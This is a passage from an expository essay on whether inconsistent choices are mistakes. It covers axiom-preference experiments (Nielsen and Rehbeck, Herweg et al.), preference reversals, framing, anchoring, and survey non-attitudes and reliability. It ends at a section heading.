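People whose answers conflict can sometimes tell which answer was wrong. Researchers can show them the conflict and ask whether they want to withdraw anything. An answer that someone would withdraw after seeing what it implies is a mistake by their own judgment. People can also give the same mistaken answer every time, and someone who changes their answer may stand by both versions.

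The statistician Leonard Savage once found such a mistake in his own choices. In Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between gambles. In one well-known version of the problem, the prize depends on a ticket drawn from a hundred:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, option A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Problem 1, option B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
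| Problem 2, option A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Problem 2, option B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose A in problem 1 because it is certain, and B in problem 2 because it offers five times the prize at nearly the same odds. Within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, so only the first eleven tickets should matter, and each option's payoffs on those tickets are the same in both problems. Savage's own theory included this "sure-thing principle", but he broke it by choosing A in problem 1 and B in problem 2. On reflection he switched to A in problem 2 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He granted that preferences are subjective and in one sense cannot be wrong, but thought that in "a different, more subtle sense they can be".

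Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, built an experiment to detect errors in Savage's sense. They define mistakes as choices that violate an axiom and that the person would not stand by after understanding what the axiom and the choices imply. They leave open how mistakes arise, so both a random slip, like those in the tremble model, and a careful misjudgment can count.

### A cycle and three ways out of it

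In one kind of test, researchers ask people which rules they want their choices to follow, then give them choices where they are likely to break those rules. When someone's choice conflicts with a rule they wanted to follow, the researchers show them the two together. The person can then change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict as it is.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) uses three lotteries to show what this involves for transitivity. A single random draw determines what each lottery pays.

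| Lottery | 40% of draws | 30% of draws | 30% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Suppose someone who wants their choices to be transitive chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. Each choice makes sense for a person who wants to avoid regret. With A they might get €5 when B would have paid €14, with B they might get €3 when C would have paid €9, and with C they might get €9 when A would have paid €24. Herweg and colleagues report that 21 of 100 people made the same three choices in a 1991 experiment with smaller stakes.

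Changing any one of the choices ends the cycle, but each change produces a different ranking. If the person takes back the choice of A over C, the ranking is C, B, A. Taking back C over B gives B, A, C, and taking back B over A gives A, C, B. The axiom therefore requires the person to take back at least one answer, but only they can say which. They can also decide that avoiding regret matters more to them than transitivity, drop the axiom, and keep all three answers.

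### Which rules people want

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, on transitivity and five other axioms:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if you choose A from A, B and C, you still choose A when C is unavailable.
- **Stochastic dominance:** you choose the lottery that gives the better chance of winning more than any given amount.
- **Independence:** if you choose A over B, you make the same choice when each is mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion.
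- **Branch independence:** if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing it with another common part does not change your choice.
- **Consistency:** if you choose A over B, you do so every time.

Allais's problems test branch independence by changing the prize that both options give for tickets 12 to 100 from $500,000 to nothing. The kidney studies measured how consistent people's answers were.

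Saying that one approves of a rule has no consequences, so Nielsen and Rehbeck attached money to the answer. Participants decided whether a computer should apply each rule for them. If they selected transitivity and it came up for payment, they would choose between two pairs of lotteries, and the computer would make the third choice that followed from those two. If they hadn't selected it, they would make the third choice themselves. They knew only that the lotteries would pay between $0 and $30, so anyone who expected to want exceptions had a reason to decline the rule. The measure is imperfect because people may select a rule partly to save effort, and those who expect to obey it anyway gain little else from selecting it.

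Participants might also have selected rules because an experimenter offered them. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each axiom with a "control axiom" that reversed its conclusion. Under the control for transitivity, someone who preferred A to B and B to C would get C instead of A. Between 82% and 90% of participants selected each real axiom, and between 5% and 15% selected each control.

The participants then made 33 lottery choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke violations. Of those who had selected independence, 75% broke it at least once. Selecting an axiom evidently did not help people follow it. Overall, they broke the axioms they had selected 30% of the time and the ones they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

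When participants saw their conflicts, they resolved them as follows:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
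| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All controls | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, participants changed both the choice and the rule, or changed a choice in a way that still broke the rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistaken choices. That share depends heavily on which questions they asked, because stochastic dominance accounts for 41% of the conflicts and people rarely changed their choices to fit it. If every axiom counted equally, the share of changed choices would be 57%.

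The figure for consistency is the most relevant to the volunteer who gives the kidney to A eight times out of ten. When participants had answered the same question in two different ways, they usually made the answers match. But someone who hardly cares which lottery they get loses almost nothing by doing this, so the change doesn't necessarily reveal a clear preference that the earlier answer didn't show. In a later online experiment, one participant remarked that the choices that had broken the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", as we would expect if many violations happen when people are nearly indifferent between the options.

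### Reconsidering retirement investments

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, applied a similar procedure to a decision on which people often get advice. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices between investments that would determine how much they could spend each year after age 65. The researchers broke the independence axiom down into six simpler axioms and looked for pairs of choices that conflicted with one of them, instead of asking the students which axioms they wanted to follow.

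One of these axioms requires people to treat a two-stage gamble like a one-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities. For example, a 50% chance of entering a draw that wins half the time should be treated as a 25% chance of winning. Of the 237 students who came back for another session two to four weeks later, 26% had at first chosen differently depending on how the investments were laid out. The researchers showed these students both decisions on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both or differently. Students who said "the same" could then change either decision.

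Among these 237 students, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4% in the original answers to 8.4% at the end of the second session. Random answers would give 50%. Intransitive choices fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. The only inconsistencies that did not decline, even after several rounds of reconsideration, were with an axiom that people might break because they anticipate regret.

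Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a model that assumes expected utility theory and treats remaining contradictions as random error. The errors became smaller with each round, but the students' estimated attitude to risk did not change systematically. Averaging the original answers would therefore have given a similar estimate for the group to averaging the corrected ones. The corrections could still matter a lot to an adviser recommending an investment to one student. The students were about 21 years old and had no money at stake, so their answers may be a poor guide to how people close to retirement would choose.

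### People who stand by their choices

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had found less support for the axioms in 1974. They gave 29 people hypothetical problems, including some like those Allais had put to Savage, and then presented arguments for and against their choices. Few people changed their answers, and violations of Savage's principle persisted.

Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated the test with larger samples and real payments. They showed each participant an argument against that participant's own choices, so people who had obeyed the principle read a reason to break it. An earlier version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants violated the principle systematically only after reading the arguments. If people broke the principle only because they had never understood it, we would expect explanations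 to reduce the violations, although a persuasive argument can also lead someone into an error.

In the 2026 version, Herweg and colleagues report an experiment at the University of Bonn that was closer to Nielsen and Rehbeck's. They tested stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a different version of consistency, which requires people to treat two lotteries alike if they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. They left out the control axioms and called the rules "choice assistants". They laid out the lotteries so that participants could see what each would pay on the same draw, which made possible regret visible. Participants could revise their answers even if they had declined the axiom or had never broken it, and they revised all the choices related to an axiom at once.

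Herweg and colleagues count a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person ended up both wanting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up doing neither. They examined the behaviour of 237 participants on each axiom, which gave 948 cases. In 59% of cases the participant never broke the axiom, and in 16% the behaviour was ambiguous. Of the remaining quarter, about 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes. Counted by person, 55 participants broke axioms only intentionally, 26 broke them only by mistake, and 26 never broke any. More than half of the participants fitted none of these descriptions.

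### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected an axiom and then broken it, so they could not observe anyone who rejected an axiom from the start and broke it on purpose. When Herweg and colleagues also left out people who had rejected the axiom at the start, the share of clear violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for stochastic dominance. Herweg and colleagues had maintained in the 2024 version that their findings also held under Nielsen and Rehbeck's method. The revised figures support this only in part, since under that method intentional violations no longer clearly outnumber mistakes for any axiom.

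However, the approach in Bonn has a bias of its own. If a participant breaks an axiom and then clicks through the revision screens without changing anything, the violation counts as intentional if they declined the axiom at the start, but ambiguous if they selected it. In about 71% of the intentional cases, the participant had declined the axiom all along, so some of them may have clicked through passively rather than deliberately kept their choices. Declining a rule may also just mean that someone likes to make their own choices.

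Nearly everyone in Ohio wanted the axioms, so leaving people out would matter little there. But in Bonn, 83% wanted stochastic dominance, 68% wanted transitivity, and only 40% wanted branch independence, compared with 82% in Ohio. Herweg and colleagues suspect that the absurd control axioms in the Ohio study made the real ones look better by comparison. Their own study also described the axioms more precisely, which could have made it easier to think of exceptions. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning whether people see the controls.

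Showing people what they might regret seems to explain less. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 participants the same lotteries, but presented them as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, like those in Ohio. Intentional violations still made up 83% of the clear cases for transitivity and 87% for branch independence.

Whether participants chose a stochastically dominated lottery depended on how the lotteries were displayed. In one problem, both lotteries gave a 20% chance of €30, but one gave a 42% chance of €9 and the other a 38% chance, and both paid nothing otherwise. When participants saw the amounts matched draw by draw or described in words, 52% chose a dominated lottery in at least one of two such problems. None of those who saw plain lists did. The lists made the better lottery obvious, which suggests that the other participants had overlooked it. But the lists also didn't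 show the draws on which the better lottery would pay nothing and the worse one €30, so they removed a possible reason for choosing the worse lottery.

The particular lotteries probably matter as well. Among people who had selected transitivity and then either gave it up or changed their choices to fit it, 43% gave it up in Bonn and about 7% in Ohio. For stochastic dominance, the figures are 13% in Bonn and about 42% in Ohio. The studies counted cases differently, so the comparison is rough, but if one design generally favoured the axioms, its figures would be lower for both.

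### Are the axioms too hard to understand?

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the Ohio data one axiom at a time to test whether people changed their choices more often to fit an axiom than to fit its control. The difference was clear only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. They point out that stochastic dominance and both independence axioms involve mixtures of lotteries, so people may not recognise a violation even after an explanation.

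Bayle and colleagues also interpret violations of independence as a rejection of the axiom. That is a different claim, since a person has to understand a rule to reject it. The Ohio participants also changed their choice to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the axiom. For the other axioms, there may have been too little data to show a clear difference. Only seven conflicts involved the control for consistency, so the comparison could only have detected a very large effect.

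Bayle and colleagues then repeated the test for irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. Participants who had selected and broken the axiom took back 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the control. This confirms the direction of the original result, but the same measure had given 71% and 17% in the Ohio laboratory.

The online participants' approval of the rules is also hard to interpret. Among them, 78% selected the axiom and 51% selected its control, so at least 29% selected both, although the two rules lead to opposite choices. Many of these people probably didn't understand the rules or didn't read them carefully.

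### Changing answers to please the experimenter

A participant who sees two of their answers next to an explanation of why they conflict may guess that the researcher wants the answers to match. A changed answer would then reflect politeness or embarrassment. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to prevent this by telling participants that there were no right or wrong answers and letting them resolve a conflict in either direction.

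The control axioms provide some evidence that this worked. If participants had deferred to whatever rule was on the screen, they would have changed their choices to fit the controls as readily as the axioms. Instead, when they resolved a conflict by changing only the choice or only the rule, they kept the axiom 79% of the time and the control 36% of the time. People who select controls may be unusual, but those who had selected both an axiom and its control showed a similar difference, changing their choices in 40% of conflicts with the axiom and 19% of those with the control.

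However, the controls cannot rule out that some participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants could easily tell which rules an economist would find sensible, so someone eager to please would follow transitivity and drop its opposite. Herweg and colleagues report that Benjamin and colleagues made a related objection: a plausible rule is itself an argument for following it, and the Ohio participants saw no argument against doing so.

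Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, which asked 500 people about independence alone, gives another reason for caution. Participants changed their choices in 31% of their conflicts with the axiom and 31% of their conflicts with the control. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, were twice as likely to change their choice to fit the axiom as to drop the axiom. People who scored above average did both about equally often. If people changed their choices because they saw the point of the axiom, we would expect better reasoners to do so more often. Some participants may have used the rule to settle a choice they found difficult, rather than out of deference or to correct an error.

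As a placebo, Benjamin and colleagues asked students about half of the time to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of these pairs, compared with 46.0% of pairs that conflicted, so being asked to reconsider rarely made students change their answers by itself. The placebo cannot measure how many students changed a conflicting pair because they thought they were supposed to be consistent, since a pair that agrees creates no such pressure.

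The experiments by Slovic and Tversky and by Humphrey and Kruse suggest that the pressure to change an answer has limits. Many participants kept their answers even after reading explicit arguments against their choices, which are a stronger cue to switch than a neutral screen.

### Conflicts that people leave in place

In 37% of the conflicts in Ohio, participants kept both the axiom and the choice that broke it. Some of them were probably tired. They left 31% of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise for a given axiom and 40% at their last, although this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, so they selected more axioms and had more conflicts to go through. In that version, the share of conflicts they left in place rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

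Participants in the laboratory could also leave a conflict in place by doing nothing. Online participants had to state whether they wanted to keep the rule and whether they wanted to keep their choices. They still left 40% of their conflicts with the independence rule unresolved, compared with 47% in the laboratory, so the effort of making a change can explain only a small part of the unresolved conflicts.

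Confusion may explain more of the unresolved conflicts. Participants left 41% to 49% of conflicts in place for the three axioms that involve mixtures, but only 13% to 19% for the others. They were also nearly as likely to leave a conflict with a control axiom, such as the opposite of transitivity, as with a real one. Few people can be deeply committed to a rule like that, so keeping a rule often doesn't show a considered commitment to it.

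But it can be reasonable to keep both the axiom and the choice that conflicts with it. A participant who selected an axiom asked the computer to apply it to lotteries they hadn't seen, while the choice concerned one particular pair. Someone might trust the axiom in general and still regard this pair as an exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention an argument by Itzhak Gilboa and two co-authors that people naturally encounter such conflicts, and sometimes follow the rule, sometimes the particular judgment, without giving up either.

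An analyst who "corrected" every violation to fit the axioms would therefore make the same change as the participants in 47% of cases. In another 50%, the analyst would overrule a choice that the participant had kept after seeing that it conflicted with the axiom. Whether a person's judgment on reflection should settle what they value is a separate question.

### Moral and policy questions

These experiments all concern money. The retirement survey comes closest to a policy question because governments and employers choose default investments for people. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that researchers could also apply their method to social choice rules, which combine many people's preferences into one decision. Benjamin and colleagues relate their procedure to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state people reach when they adjust their particular judgments and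 general principles until the two are consistent. Rawls was writing about moral judgments, so researchers might apply the procedure to moral choices too.

The kidney volunteer who decides by years of life, and by dependants when the years are close, would be a good person to test. The volunteer applied this rule without a slip and still produced a cycle among three patients. On seeing the cycle, the volunteer might decide that a difference of four years matters after all. That would mean withdrawing the threshold and changing every other answer that depended on it. Or the volunteer might keep the threshold and conclude that choices between patients don't have to be transitive.

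Researchers would have to change the design in several ways. They can't reward participants with kidneys, so selecting a rule would have no real consequences unless they tied it to something such as a donation to charity. Participants would probably feel more pressure to give the respectable answer, because changing an answer can make them look fairer as well as more consistent. Control rules would also be harder to find. Hardly anyone wants the opposite of transitivity, but many people sincerely hold the opposite of a moral rule such as "doctors must ignore a patient's past crimes".

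Some axioms are also less convincing when the prize goes to someone else. Suppose a volunteer thinks two patients have equal claims to a kidney and would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either one, so that both have a chance. This preference breaks the independence axiom, under which a coin toss between two equally good options is exactly as good as either option. The volunteer probably wouldn't call it a mistake, because they care about how the choice is made as well as who benefits. A defender of the axiom could reply that getting a kidney after a fair draw is a different outcome from getting it without one. But if researchers can redescribe outcomes this way whenever someone breaks an axiom, they can no longer use violations to find mistakes.

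## Answers shaped by the question, and answers without an opinion

To take back an answer, a person needs something to judge it by, such as a rule they want to follow or another answer they trust more. People who construct their preferences as they answer may have no such standard, because each way of asking can lead them to an answer that seems right at the time. In three well-known experiments, people's answers changed a lot when researchers changed the format of a question, its wording, or a number that people saw beforehand.

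### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The casino players who chose a safe bet but asked a higher price for the long shot were taking part in a repeat of a laboratory study, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). The original study tested whether people attend mainly to the probabilities when they choose between bets and to the amounts of money when they price them. It used pairs of bets with nearly the same average value. For example, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

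In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair and about an hour later named the lowest price they would sell each bet for. They chose the safe bet about half the time. But 73% of the students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The table shows how often choices and prices disagreed in this experiment and two later ones.

| | Selling prices, imaginary money | Buying prices, imaginary money | Selling prices, real money |
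|---|---|---|---|
| People | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Favoured the same bet both times | 54% | 60% | 63% |
| Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 3% | 13% | 5% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random error could explain this. They supposed that each person truly prefers one of the bets and reports the opposite with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. No such probabilities fit any of the three experiments. The model comes closest if half of the true preferences are for each bet, but then the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, and they were not. Indifference does not explain the reversals either. The students rated how strongly they preferred the bets they chose, and the ratings were as high for choices they later reversed as for the others.

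The experiment with buying prices used 49 pairs of bets and shows that people attended to different things when choosing and when pricing. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the long shot carried the smaller one. The size of the loss made no difference to the prices. The ratio of the two prizes influenced the prices but had no correlation with the choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downwards enough. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point.

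In the experiment with real money, the students answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven of the 14 still produced the predicted reversals. The experimenter then tried to persuade them to change their answers. If necessary, he described how he could take their money by selling them the long shot at their own price, swapping it for the safe bet they liked better, and buying that back for less. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about this scheme. Two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

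### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked two groups of students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and gave both groups the same choice in different words. The first group, of 152 students, chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain result. The second group, of 155 students, chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain result.

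Each student saw one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost matters a little less to them than the one before. Saving 200 people then seems more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the certain programme attractive. In the other version, 400 deaths seem more than two thirds as bad as 600, which makes the gamble attractive.

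Someone who believes in fixed preferences can object that the two versions may not mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the certain programme really is better in the version about saving people.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems avoids this ambiguity. They asked 150 students to make two decisions together, one between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The certain gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of the students. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing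 $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When 86 other students saw the combined options, all of them chose the better one. Most people would therefore probably take back the original pair of answers. No similar calculation shows which version of the disease problem brings out the better answer.

### Prices that start from a random number

An anchor is a number that people consider before giving a numerical answer and that pulls their answer towards it. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed that an anchor can influence what people will pay even when they know it is arbitrary. In the study, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would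 pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

Nevertheless, over 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. The answers contained a clear signal about which product each student preferred, but very little about its dollar value to them.

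The students may not have known what keyboards cost, so Ariely and colleagues also tested an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price. They had 132 people listen to it for 30 seconds. Some were then asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others for 50 cents, and the rest saw no price. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. People who had considered 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. In every group, people asked for steadily more as the noise got longer, as if they had a definite price per second, but the gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds.

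Competition did not close the gap either. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight students bid against each other to be paid for listening to noises. Bids within each group became more similar over time, but the level they settled around depended on the anchor. The average payment per noise was 59 cents in groups that had first considered a dollar and 8 cents in groups that had first considered 10 cents. An economist who saw only one of these markets would have had no reason to doubt its price.

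In another experiment, each person considered three anchors, either rising from 10 to 90 cents or falling from 90 to 10, with a different noise each time. On the last noise, people who had started at 90 cents still asked for more (63 cents) than people who had started at 10 (45 cents), although the anchor they had just seen was much lower. Ariely and colleagues think that people treat their first answer as a precedent and keep later answers consistent with it. Someone who does this would score well on response stability because they remember what they said, even if their first answer was arbitrary.

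Anchors may affect how people convert a feeling into money more than they affect the feeling itself. When people ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the anchor had no clear effect on its rank. The 1979 ratings of how serious different deaths are showed the same pattern. People agreed on the order, but their answers implied very different dollar values.

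### Replication and practice

Preference reversals have the strongest record of the three. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found them among the casino players, both in bets that win money on average and in bets that lose it. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods caused the reversals, but their own 1979 experiment, which used real payments, produced them too. The disease problem also holds up. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated it in 36 samples and found an effect in the same direction, about half the size of the original.

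Evidence that anchors affect prices is mixed. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant noise and found a much smaller effect than the original. Anchors probably do shift prices, but a threefold difference like the one for the keyboard is not a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

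Plott has argued that people discover their preferences through practice, so odd answers in an unfamiliar task are weak evidence of what they want once they know the task. In support of this, reversals disappeared in the experimental markets Slovic describes, where people got feedback and lost money when they were inconsistent. List found in 2003 that experienced traders of sports cards were much less inclined than novices to overvalue an item just because they owned it. But pricing the noise nine times did not help the students. This may be because a trader who overvalues a card misses a good deal and can notice it, while the students got no sign that their price for the noise was wrong.

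If that is the reason, practice won't help much with many questions about values, because few people ever allocate a kidney or pay for a wetland, and those who do may never find out whether they chose well.

Larger samples will not remove these effects either, because the effects push most people in the same direction. If Tversky and Kahneman had given the version about saving lives to 15,200 students instead of 152, about 72% would probably still have chosen the certain result. Similarly, a company training a language model will not remove the effects of its instructions by hiring more raters if they all read the same ones. If half the students had read each version, about 47% overall would have chosen the certain result, but that figure is only the average for two wordings and would change if the researchers added a third.

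### Interviewing the same people for four years

Some people may have no opinion until an interviewer asks for one. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded this in 1964 from a panel survey, which had asked the same Americans about the same policies in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse estimated from congressmen's votes that 18 in 20 congressmen would have taken the same side both times.

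Converse also noticed that the answers from 1956 predicted the answers from 1960 about as well as those from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have been worse predictors. He proposed that the public consists of two groups, people with a fixed opinion and people with none, who answer at random. He called an answer from someone in the random group a non-attitude.

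Converse tested this model on the question that seemed most likely to fit it, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The answers from successive interviews correlated at only 0.24. If everyone either held a fixed opinion or answered at random, then the people who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been answering at random, and their answers from 1958 and 1960 should be unrelated. Among people who had not changed sides, the correlation should be 0.47 rather than 1, because some of them had also answered at random and happened to repeat themselves. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. Converse concluded that less than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. Other questions fit the model less well, and he thought a small number of people had genuinely changed their minds on those.

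Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed inconsistent answers on the questions. In his model, people have to express their attitudes through vague questions and response categories, so someone with a steady attitude can give different answers. Achen estimated how much error this causes, applied the estimate to the earlier findings, and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to this error.

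Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five surveys with three interviews each, and found that it depended on features of the question. Questions with more response options tended to be more reliable. *Reliability of survey data* notes that survey answers about things other than attitudes also contain substantial error, so an unstable answer doesn't by itself show that the person had no attitude.

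Converse had anticipated part of this criticism. He looked at people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview, and found that their answers on it were much more stable. The questions therefore seemed clear enough for people who cared. However, these people may also have had stronger opinions. If their views are far from the point where they would change sides, the same amount of error will flip fewer of their answers.

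### What three interviews can separate

A low correlation between two interviews could mean that attitudes changed or that the questions measured them badly. With three interviews, there is a way to separate these. Write r12 for the correlation between answers in the first and second interviews, and r23 and r13 for the other two pairs. Then

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

To see why, let R be the reliability, and let s12 and s23 be the correlations between people's true attitudes from one interview to the next. Error multiplies each true correlation by R, so the observed correlations are r12 = R × s12 and r23 = R × s23. If attitudes change step by step, the true correlation between the first and third interviews is s12 × s23, so r13 = R × s12 × s23. Multiplying r12 by r23 and dividing by r13 leaves R.

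The formula assumes that the errors in different interviews are independent, which fails if people remember an earlier answer and repeat it. It also assumes that the question is equally reliable each time, and that a person's attitude in the first interview affects their attitude in the third only through their attitude in the second.

Suppose answers from successive interviews correlate at 0.50, and answers from the first and third interviews correlate at 0.35. The reliability is 0.25/0.35, or 0.71. Dividing 0.50 by 0.71 gives a correlation of 0.70 between people's true attitudes in successive interviews, which falls to 0.49 over the whole period. The answers contain some error, but people's attitudes also changed a lot.

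If all three correlations are 0.45, as in the pattern Converse found, the reliability is 0.2025/0.45, or 0.45. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.45 by this reliability gives a true correlation of 1. According to the formula, and in Achen's interpretation, nobody's attitude has changed relative to anyone else's, and more than half of the variation in the answers is error.

But Converse's interpretation also fits. If 45% of people hold fixed opinions, the other 55% answer at random, and both groups are evenly divided between yes and no, every pair of interviews will also correlate at 0.45. Calling the question 45% reliable is then misleading, because it measures some people's opinions perfectly and gets only random answers from the rest.

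Converse's test of people who change sides cannot settle the matter for an evenly divided yes-or-no question. If everyone leaned to one side and gave that answer about 84% of the time, the correlations would also be 0.45. People who changed sides between the first two interviews would be as likely to have given their usual answer in the first as in the second, so their second answer would not help predict their third. The correlation between those two answers would be zero, as in Converse's model. Each possible sequence of three answers would also be as common in this population as in Converse's. For example, 59% of people in either population would give the same answer all three times.

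A fourth interview would help distinguish Converse's population from one in which everyone leans to one side. In Converse's population, 21% of people would say yes twice and no twice, compared with 11% in the other. The kidney studies repeated questions enough times to observe such differences directly. On controversial pairs, the volunteers' response stability ranged from 50% to 100%, which suggests that people are spread between certainty and answering at random.

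Three correlations of 0.45 can also arise when the attitudes themselves change. Suppose the question has a reliability of 0.9, but people's real attitudes vary around a lasting average, so that the attitudes on any two occasions correlate at only 0.5. Every observed correlation is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the formula wrongly gives a reliability of 0.45 and perfect stability. The step-by-step assumption fails because attitudes in the third interview depend on each person's lasting average, which the second interview captures only in part. *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use* warns that in panels measuring media habits, failure of this assumption can make reliability look too low and stability too high.

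Panel data can show whether attitudes drift over the years, because drift makes the correlation between the first and third interviews (r13) smaller than the other correlations. They can also show that much of the variation does not build up over time. But three interviews cannot show whether this variation comes from a vague question, from people with no opinion, or from attitudes that really move back and forth, as in a random preference model.

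### Conflicting considerations

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) rejected both explanations. They objected that "measurement error" was little more than a name for unexplained variation, and that Converse had meant his claim for highly abstract issues. In their theory, most people have reasons to favour either side of most issues. When asked a question, they think of a few of these reasons and answer accordingly. Chance and recent events, including earlier survey questions, influence which reasons come to mind.

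One of their examples comes from interviews by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild. One interviewee, Vincent Sartori, couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes because he had many opinions that conflicted. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at people on welfare who refused to work.

The theory can explain both why people's answers change at random and why the question influences them. Suppose a person knows ten reasons that bear on a policy, seven in favour and three against. If they answer from the first reason they think of, they will support the policy 70% of the time. If they think of three different reasons and follow the majority, they will support it 82% of the time, so more thought makes their answers more consistent. An earlier question that brings up a reason against the policy will lower both figures, although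 the person still knows the same ten reasons.

Zaller and Feldman recall a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness. *Decomposing Public Opinion* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) mentions the counterargument that many such effects occur because people learn something from the questions. People may have learned here that the two permissions could be part of an exchange, which is a good reason to change their answer.

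Zaller and Feldman also present panel data from 1980. In January and again in June, interviewers asked the same people whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia and whether the government should cut services to reduce spending. Each answer was counted as one side, the other side, "middle" or "unsure". Only about half of the people gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. But most of the changes were to or from "middle" or "unsure". Only 13% crossed from one side to the other on Russia, and 10% on services. This looks more like people with weak or mixed feelings than people choosing sides at random.

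### Averaging many questions

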